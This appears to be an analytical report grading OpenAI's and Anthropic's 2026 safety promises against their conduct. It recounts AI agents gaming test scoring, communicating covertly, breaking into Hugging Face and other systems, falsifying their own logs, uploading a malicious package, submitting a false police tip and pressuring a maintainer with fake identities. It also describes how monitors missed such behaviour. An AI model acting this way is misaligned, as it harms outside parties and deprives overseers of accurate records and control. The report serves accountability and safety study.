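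Not For Private Gain makes a stronger point about how OpenAI's wording changes when a state can enforce it. OpenAI's older safety framework, last updated in April 2025, commits it to working with outsiders on testing. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules, but that one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework also covers models used inside the company, while the new one is largely about models released to others. OpenAI has not withdrawn the stricter promises, but it seems to have kept some of them out of the document it could be fined for violating.

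California does not appear to have used the memorandum against OpenAI either. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, names both the foundation and the company as defendants, but its caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. This is understandable, because the memorandum has no clause requiring secure test environments, and it would be hard to prove what a director was considering when making a safety decision.

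### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, so his account is especially relevant to anyone who relies on system cards. In early October 2026 he resigned after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's "culture is broken". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, describes Robinson's job as leading transparency work on the safety team.

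Robinson's main objection is to trial and error. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. He says this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable. He wants AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection. He also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) took these quotations from TechCrunch. In them, Robinson doesn't accuse OpenAI of breaking a particular promise, so they can't settle any of the grades above. He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own.

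OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied with a statement that did not address Robinson's point about culture. It contained six claims.

| What OpenAI said | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Its models do not become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure" | No, because it names no limit |
| It pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down | Partly |
| It is strengthening security where it researches and tests models | Hardly |
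| It is training models to complete tasks responsibly | Only in models it has released |
| It is expanding its work with outside evaluators | Yes |
| It is improving real-time monitoring, so as to catch problems earlier in training | Hardly |

The first two claims describe current practice. The other four could be read as promises, but none has a date or a measure. The claim about pausing has some support, since OpenAI had written in its August newsletter that it was slowing some of its most advanced training runs and had taken a two-week pause. Kolter's testimony about delayed models is independent of the newsletter, though it still comes from a director. But the phrase "when we need to" leaves the decision to pause with OpenAI.

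OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers security and monitoring, followed on 18 November. It describes how the company isolates models during research and monitors them when staff use them. Readers can compare that description with later incidents but cannot inspect the systems.

OpenAI followed through most clearly on its promise about outside evaluators. On 16 November, six weeks after the reply and on the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The announcement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. I would say OpenAI kept this promise on time, though this is a pilot and OpenAI had set no target.

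## What did OpenAI promise after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and what has it done?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of copies as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. It meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test would score them, so that they could cheat. According to Xinhua's summary of Hugging Face's statement, they gained access to five customer datasets.

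OpenAI described the incident, and related behaviour by its agents, in a long series of statements.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Its models broke into Hugging Face, and it will share more when its investigation is complete |
| 24 July | It will publish a technical report (no date) |
| 28 July | The models also got into accounts on four other services |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood Research will assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings |
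| Early August | Agents had been communicating without permission since May |
| 26 August | A technical report, with a plan to prevent a repeat |
| 5 September | It had not disclosed an incident on a German wiki, and will publish rules for disclosure "in upcoming weeks" |
| 16 September | Six more incidents, and targets for disclosing future ones |
| 25 September | An update on data that its agents had sent to outside services |
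| 18 November | A post on how it manages risk, two days after California sued |

OpenAI's three promises to publish material all count as kept on time. On 24 July it gave Fortune no timeline for the technical report, but by 29 July it was promising the report "in the coming weeks", according to another Fortune (2026) article. The report came out four weeks later, along with the outside investigators' findings. The disclosure rules took only 11 days.

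### From a security problem to misaligned models

In July OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". Its main lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with what models can do. It listed alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, as one of three things to strengthen.

By late August, OpenAI was describing the same events largely as a failure of alignment. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns in the agents' behaviour: they cheated to score well, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from each other. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred".

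This explanation is more useful to outsiders, because an agent inclined to cheat may look for another security hole after one is patched. But the explanation can also draw attention away from the people who set up the test. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that many security experts thought basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told them it was "a combination" of models improving faster than OpenAI expected and the company having things to fix.

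Several of the facts changed as well, or turned out to be incomplete.

| Subject | OpenAI in July | OpenAI in August |
|---|---|---|
| When the trouble began | During a test of hacking skill | In training runs in May |
| Who noticed | "OpenAI’s security team discovered this anomalous activity internally" | Its security team got the decisive alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in |
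| OpenAI's own systems | The agents moved through its research environment | They also gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers |
| Missing safeguards | Switched off to measure hacking ability | Monitors that read the agents' reasoning did not cover these tests either |

The July sentence about who noticed is true, but it gives OpenAI too much credit. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

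OpenAI's July explanation of the safeguards was also only partly adequate. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off a filter that blocks dangerous hacking, since it would spoil a test of hacking ability, but a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff would not spoil the test in the same way. OpenAI said in August that it had focused this kind of monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents, rather than on research.

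On 28 July OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. By then it had begun rebuilding the research cluster that its agents had taken over, so the statement is easiest to defend if it referred only to other companies' systems. OpenAI also said that day that it had deactivated and locked away the main model involved, but the next day it found and shut down another version from the same family.

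The most damaging new facts were about earlier warnings. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent use an improvised message board and get onto the internet. On 27 June an alarm led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using such a board, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests two days later.

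OpenAI disclosed the 27 June decision in its 38-page technical report but left it out of the shorter blog post it published the same day, which far more people are likely to read. In the post, OpenAI came close to admitting fault by writing that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the report it wrote only that they "could have".

### What outsiders revealed first

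Hugging Face announced the break-in first and was also quicker than OpenAI to give details. In late July it published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed, while OpenAI's own update was seven bullet points. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had already asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also wanted $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defences. The August report largely met his request for details.

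OpenAI volunteered some bad news at the Black Hat security conference in early August, when two of its researchers revealed that the trouble had begun in May, during training (Gravestein, 2026). Until then, outsiders had believed that it began with the July tests.

But on 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the case. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

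Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and had kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* summarises this report and a spokesperson's denial that the legal team had discouraged an investigation.

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's defence that the wiki case resembled examples of misalignment it had already shared. Researchers may learn little from another example of a known pattern, but the owner of an affected website can't find out what happened to it from an example about another site. OpenAI also said it was still notifying people whom its models had affected "in less significant ways", so by September it had only partly fulfilled its 28 July promise to keep notifying the owners of affected services.

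OpenAI also said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objects that OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when (Fortune (2026)), so the public can't tell whether OpenAI reported in time.

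According to the same article, Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman, and his colleague Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan complained that the company refused to answer.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The best check on OpenAI's account is the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

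The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in late May and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July. The 27 June alarm fell within the period, but the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs, so they could say very little about the company.

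Their findings go further than OpenAI's in three respects, the first of which is scale. In its blog post, OpenAI quotes agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", but does not say how common refusals were. Wijk and colleagues found that once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined it. Refusals were therefore rare, at least among the agents that used the board.

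They also explain the motive more clearly. In July OpenAI said the agents wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that understanding the scoring was a stronger motive, since many of the agents already believed their tasks were impossible. By August OpenAI was also saying that agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of mistaken beliefs about the scoring.

The third difference is the most serious, because the two accounts appear to conflict. The agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that no attempt it observed had affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%. All the cases were small tests, and the agents' preparations were still visible. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI's monitors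 use different records from those it gave the investigators. OpenAI should say whether they do, because its plan for preventing another incident depends heavily on monitors.

Some evidence suggests that the investigation was independent. METR took no payment, and the investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. OpenAI probably wanted more than a friendly verdict, since it invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They substantially revised their report each time.

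But OpenAI could delete any non-public information. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. It also supplied about $400,000 worth of free computing. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

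They also had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

One critic complained that OpenAI had dictated restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted an inquiry more like those into American air crashes, in which investigators have broad access and control their own report. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) argued for mandatory independent audits in a letter to OpenAI on 9 September. He also accused the company of making changes that would hinder similar investigations in future.

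METR had earlier described a fuller investigation, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and examine whether the company's remedies would work. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The six-day investigation is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it provides none that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### The August plan, promise by promise

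OpenAI described its repairs in the last part of the technical report and added some details in the blog post. Six passages in the report begin with "Changes made", which suggests completed actions, but in five of them the next sentence describes work still in progress, such as "OpenAI is narrowing or removing outbound network access".

The plan has no dates, so each promise gets a year.

| Promise | Evidence by early December 2026 | Grade |
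|---|---|---|
| Cut high-risk research work off from the internet | Only OpenAI's descriptions | Unknown |
| Run untrusted code inside isolated virtual machines | OpenAI says it began requiring this in July | Unknown |
| Use its own models to test its defences regularly | Nothing that outsiders can see | Unknown |
| Build a tool that can quickly stop tests across the company | Still in development in August | Unknown |
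| Monitor the reasoning of all models that use tools | OpenAI says it requires this when training and testing its most capable models | Unknown |
| Pause an activity if staff cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | Nothing that outsiders can see | Unknown |
| Put more material about safe behaviour into early training | Nothing that outsiders can see | Unknown |
| Train models to stop safely when a task is impossible | Nothing conclusive | Unknown |
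| Set thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves in training | OpenAI gave no figures in August | Unknown |
| Test models for misbehaviour throughout their lives, even if it never releases them | In September it reported misbehaviour by an unreleased model | Partly kept |
| Set out how staff should report misbehaviour and who can stop a run | Any employee can now flag a case, but OpenAI has not published who can stop a run | Partly kept |
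| Keep its largest training run on hold until it has more evidence of alignment | Nothing conclusive | Unknown |

Ten of the 12 grades are "unknown", partly because only three months have passed. But another nine months won't make most of these promises easier to check, because the work takes place on computers that outsiders can't inspect. The organisations that OpenAI invited in November to examine its models and safeguards could check some of this work, if their terms cover the research systems and allow them to publish what they find.

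Only the 30-minute rule has a number, so the plan's precision score is one out of 12, or about 8%. The rule is a good one. On 27 June staff investigated an alarm, found real misbehaviour and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would be expected to pause the activity unless they could show that the alarm was false. But OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, so an hour could pass before anyone has to stop anything. That would still have been a great improvement, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days.

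The rule depends on the monitors raising an alarm. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it also says it used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same incident it had learned from, which is an easier test than a new kind of misbehaviour.

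OpenAI described the coverage of the monitoring differently in its two documents. In the blog post, it said it now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the technical report, it called monitoring all work with tools a "goal" and said it was "ramping up" the system. Both statements can be true, because the goal also includes weaker models and other uses, but someone who read only the post might think the work was nearly complete.

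The promise about impossible tasks is the easiest for outsiders to check. They can give a released model such a task and see whether it reports that the task can't be done, cheats or keeps trying. But good results would not show how OpenAI's unreleased models behave, and an unreleased model caused most of the trouble in July.

OpenAI also promised to slow the development of new capabilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up. Its two-week pause in training its Astra model is some evidence that it kept this promise. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing down because its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can confirm that the model wasn't released, but they have to rely on OpenAI for the reason.

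It is less clear who inside the company will oversee the plan. In July OpenAI promised to review the incident with its Safety and Security Committee and its internal Safety Advisory Group. In August it wrote that both had reviewed its repairs, but it did not publish their conclusions. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, reports that OpenAI gave its Preparedness team's work to other groups that same month, though OpenAI says the team still exists.

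### Disclosure in six business days

OpenAI made its most precise promises on 16 September. Under its new rules, any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks.

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed limit |

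If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case, the employee can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating. Chen said OpenAI was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared standard.

The slowest track is generally for complex cases that involve other organisations. The attack on Hugging Face and the posts on the German wiki would probably both have gone there, so OpenAI's deadlines would not have applied to either of the cases that led it to write the rules. The exception is reasonable because announcing a security hole before its owner has fixed it could help criminals. But the wiki case suggests that OpenAI also needs a limit for cases like these, even if only a deadline for telling the people affected.

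OpenAI published six cases alongside the rules. In these cases, its models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, looked for leaked access keys and put files on public websites without asking the user. One case, in which agents traded answers during training, closely resembles what OpenAI had described in August, so perhaps only five were entirely new.

Another weakness of the targets is that they start only when staff flag or sort a case, so they do nothing to shorten the time OpenAI takes to notice one. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all six of these cases in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin report that one dates from the previous October. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice that case.

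The grade for both targets is "unknown", because nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has met them since. To check a six-day target, you need to know when the six days began, and OpenAI does not appear to have published when its staff flagged each case or chose a track. The update of 25 September, about data agents had sent to outside services, came seven business days after the rules. That doesn't show that OpenAI missed a target, because staff may have flagged the case later, and a case involving outside services probably belonged on the slow track.

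OpenAI could fix this with very little work if every report gave the dates when the behaviour happened, when somebody flagged it and when staff assigned it to a track. It could also publish the number of cases still waiting on the slow track.

### California's lawsuit

California may obtain those dates anyway. Its attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. The state is seeking fines, repayment of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order requiring changes to the company's practices.

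*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own technical report partly supports this. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, agents in an unrelated training run found other people's Hugging Face credentials and used them to create pages on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July attack. If OpenAI discovered the May activity only after the attack, its managers could not have acted on it, but they could have acted on the alarms of 27 June and 5 July.

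The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends partly on the 50 or more incidents it allegedly acknowledged to investigators but had not made public. Withholding them did not necessarily break the September promise. Some may be older than the rules, some may be on the slow track, and the state may be splitting what OpenAI would report as one incident into several. The state also describes them all as losses of control, which may be a broader category than the misalignment cases OpenAI promised to report.

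*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If this is accurate, OpenAI withheld details from a regulator within weeks of promising the public more openness. A company has the right to contest a subpoena it considers too broad, and no court has yet decided whether OpenAI's answers were adequate.

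OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab faces this problem. That has some support, since Anthropic had disclosed unintended actions by its own models in October, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June. In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing its response to the early warnings. It has not promised to publish the results, so the lawsuit may be the public's best chance of learning who decided to continue the test and what they knew.

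## How do Anthropic's statements compare with what it did?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents itself as the most careful of the leading AI companies. For more than two years, its best evidence was a conditional promise to pause work on its models. In September 2023 it published a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's explanation that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the promise covered releasing models as well as developing them.

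### Dropping the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains that promise. The company now separates the safeguards it plans to introduce regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It must also publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "public goals" rather than "hard commitments".

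Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes a further argument that if one company paused alone, the world could become "less safe" because the least careful developers would set the pace. An executive told TIME more bluntly, in a remark Semafor repeats, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

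Anthropic learned how ambiguous the tests were by running them, and that is a fair reason to redesign a policy. Competition is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the company.

At the time, Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude without the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept those bans in the same week it gave up the pause, so it was not giving way on everything.

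In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz says many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. Semafor quotes a board member who defended flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison supports the critics more than the company, because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast knowing he would want to get free once he heard the Sirens.

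Holden Karnofsky's defence is stronger. He argues that a strict rule pressures staff to misread their tests. But that is at least as good a reason to have someone else run the tests as it is to drop the rule.

### Was it ever a promise?

Anthropic wrote in February that it had always planned the policy as "a living document". It had revised the policy three times before version 3.0, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. A defender could therefore say that nobody should have treated the pause as a promise.

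That defence is hard to accept, because Anthropic called the policy's rules "if-then" commitments. A promise that the speaker can amend still creates an obligation, though a smaller one. Anthropic had to either pause or openly change the policy before going on, and it changed the policy. So in practice it had promised the public advance notice, which has some value. But Anthropic would have impressed fewer people in 2023 if it had said that it might change the policy instead of pausing.

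The pause promise counts as dropped because, although the risk reports and roadmap deal with the same dangers, neither obliges Anthropic to stop training a model. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic never had to pause under the promise before withdrawing it. It had also acted on the old policy at least once, in May 2025, when it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons although it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold.

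Six months after dropping the promise, Anthropic did pause some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company reassigned teams after a series of incidents that summer, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. A company can evidently pause without promising to, but in February outsiders lost a published rule that they could have used to predict the next pause, or to complain if it didn't happen.

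### Anthropic revises its first explanation

Anthropic disclosed those incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's post about Hugging Face. In three cases, Claude models had got into other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and left them connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of a simulation.

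On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that claim, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about the model's beliefs. It now thought Claude had been too ready to conclude that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

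OpenAI also changed its explanation that summer, from a security problem to misaligned models. Anthropic said more explicitly that its first explanation had been wrong. It said it made the error because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and crisis advisers recommend that trade-off of accuracy for speed.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts in July, was also incomplete. While preparing material for a planned investigation by METR, Anthropic came across transcripts it had missed and then found a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for the outside investigation therefore improved the public record. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported "no other cases of similar or worse severity", which did not rule out milder ones.

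### A false tip to the police

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed some of those milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
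- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, creating accounts or buying anything, but not from submitting forms.

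The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on Wednesday 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The full gap was 81 days, closer to three months, but nobody has said publicly how much of that time Anthropic knew about the tip. If its big search in August and September found the tip, the company waited at least four weeks to tell the police. If the search covered that test and missed the tip, it was less thorough than the number of transcripts suggests. The search may also not have covered the test. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the date it found each case.

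Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the hacking incidents. This seems right for the Philadelphia tip, because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. But Anthropic had no part in that filtering, and the police replied that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". The other cases are harder to judge because Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request. It did notify every government agency involved and brief the White House.

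Anthropic also said that most of the cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip doesn't fit this explanation well, because the model did roughly what its instructions allowed. The people who wrote the instructions therefore share the blame.

### Is the internet still off?

Anthropic announced in the same post that it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It said it would keep access off until it had confirmed that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". As of early December, it does not appear to have announced an end to the suspension, but outsiders can't check whether access is still off.

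The suspension applies only to evaluations, although Anthropic's disclosure also covered internal use of Claude. It does not cover tests that outside organisations run on their own computers.

Anthropic gives no number for "reliably", and its monitors' record is mixed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a new system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person. In September the company reported that its live monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in the earlier incidents. But monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic could make its condition checkable by publishing the share of such cases its monitors must catch before it turns the internet back on.

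| Promise | Evidence by early December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| September: assess Claude's behaviour in the UK incident | Published on 23 October | Kept on time |
| September: report regularly on model behaviour, with clear criteria for what and when | Two reports in October, but nothing conclusive about the criteria | Partly kept |
| September: give METR wide access to investigate the hacking incidents | A signed agreement, but nothing conclusive about the result | Unknown |
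| October: keep the internet off in internal evaluations until monitoring is reliable | No announced end | Unknown |
| October: change training to make misbehaviour less likely | Nothing conclusive | Unknown |

The promise of regular reports does not include a number of days, unlike OpenAI's target of six business days for simple cases.

### Two accounts of the British test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in late July while testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it.

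The institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the tests ended. Anthropic published its own on 23 October in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside a second report from the institute. The two organisations agree on the main facts but emphasise different things.

| Subject | The institute, August | Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 19 instances in 122 attempts at two tests | Nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 |
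| Effect | The attempts failed, with no known real-world harm | The actions "impacted real people and organizations" |
| Conditions | It changed its testing rules afterwards | The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual hacking safeguards |
| Main concern | Agents can cause harm in research, without anyone misusing them | What the behaviour reveals about the model |

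The institute's figures come from a technical paper that Willison quotes. If both organisations count the same way, the other ten instances came from 79 attempts with other models, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and the others in about 13%. Anthropic gained nothing from leaving out the comparison, and people who read only its post could easily miss that a rival's model had behaved similarly.

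Anthropic's description of the effects is also harsher than the institute's, though the two are compatible. A maintainer who receives messages from invented people has been affected, even if the malicious code never gets into the project. Anthropic called the conduct a severe form of dishonesty. But it also correctly pointed out that the institute had left internet access on, which shifts some responsibility to the tester. The institute had already accepted some responsibility. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the institute called the incident a sign of "a shift in the risk landscape".

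The institute's second report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, weakens one of Anthropic's more reassuring findings. In a September post, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 stopped its PyPI attack when it had unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. When the institute replayed its own incident and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. These were different tests, so neither result disproves the other, but the institute's result is a reason to be less confident that Mythos 5 behaves well once it knows the facts. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

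### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, since such progress could outrun safety work. According to Cotra's (2026) summary of the July version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows that Anthropic had changed this threshold since its previous risk report.

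In the public version of that report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

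METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public sentence was misleading because it gave readers a firm answer to a question on which the company had privately admitted doubt, though it was not necessarily false, since 1.97 is less than two. Anthropic says it may redact risk reports for legal, privacy, public safety or intellectual property reasons, but it is hard to see which of these would require it to hide its own uncertainty.

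The word "expects" makes the August statement even harder to defend. Anthropic's indicator was at 1.97 and its models kept improving, so it had good reason to expect two. Anthropic could reply that one indicator is not enough to judge by, and its private estimate did lean lower.

METR also published a broader assessment that day. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out that limit and summarised the finding as development at twice the speed of a year earlier.

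Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a better reason than companies usually have, since the subject is how to build AI faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all.

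METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it published a review that found weak support for the conclusion of the same section in the February risk report (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to revise the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic also had the right to veto their review of another section, in the August report, but neither blocked nor redacted it. A company that lets critics read its private reports and publish unwelcome conclusions deserves more trust than one that doesn't, though a company with a right of veto could stop allowing this at any time.

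### The threshold in a share prospectus

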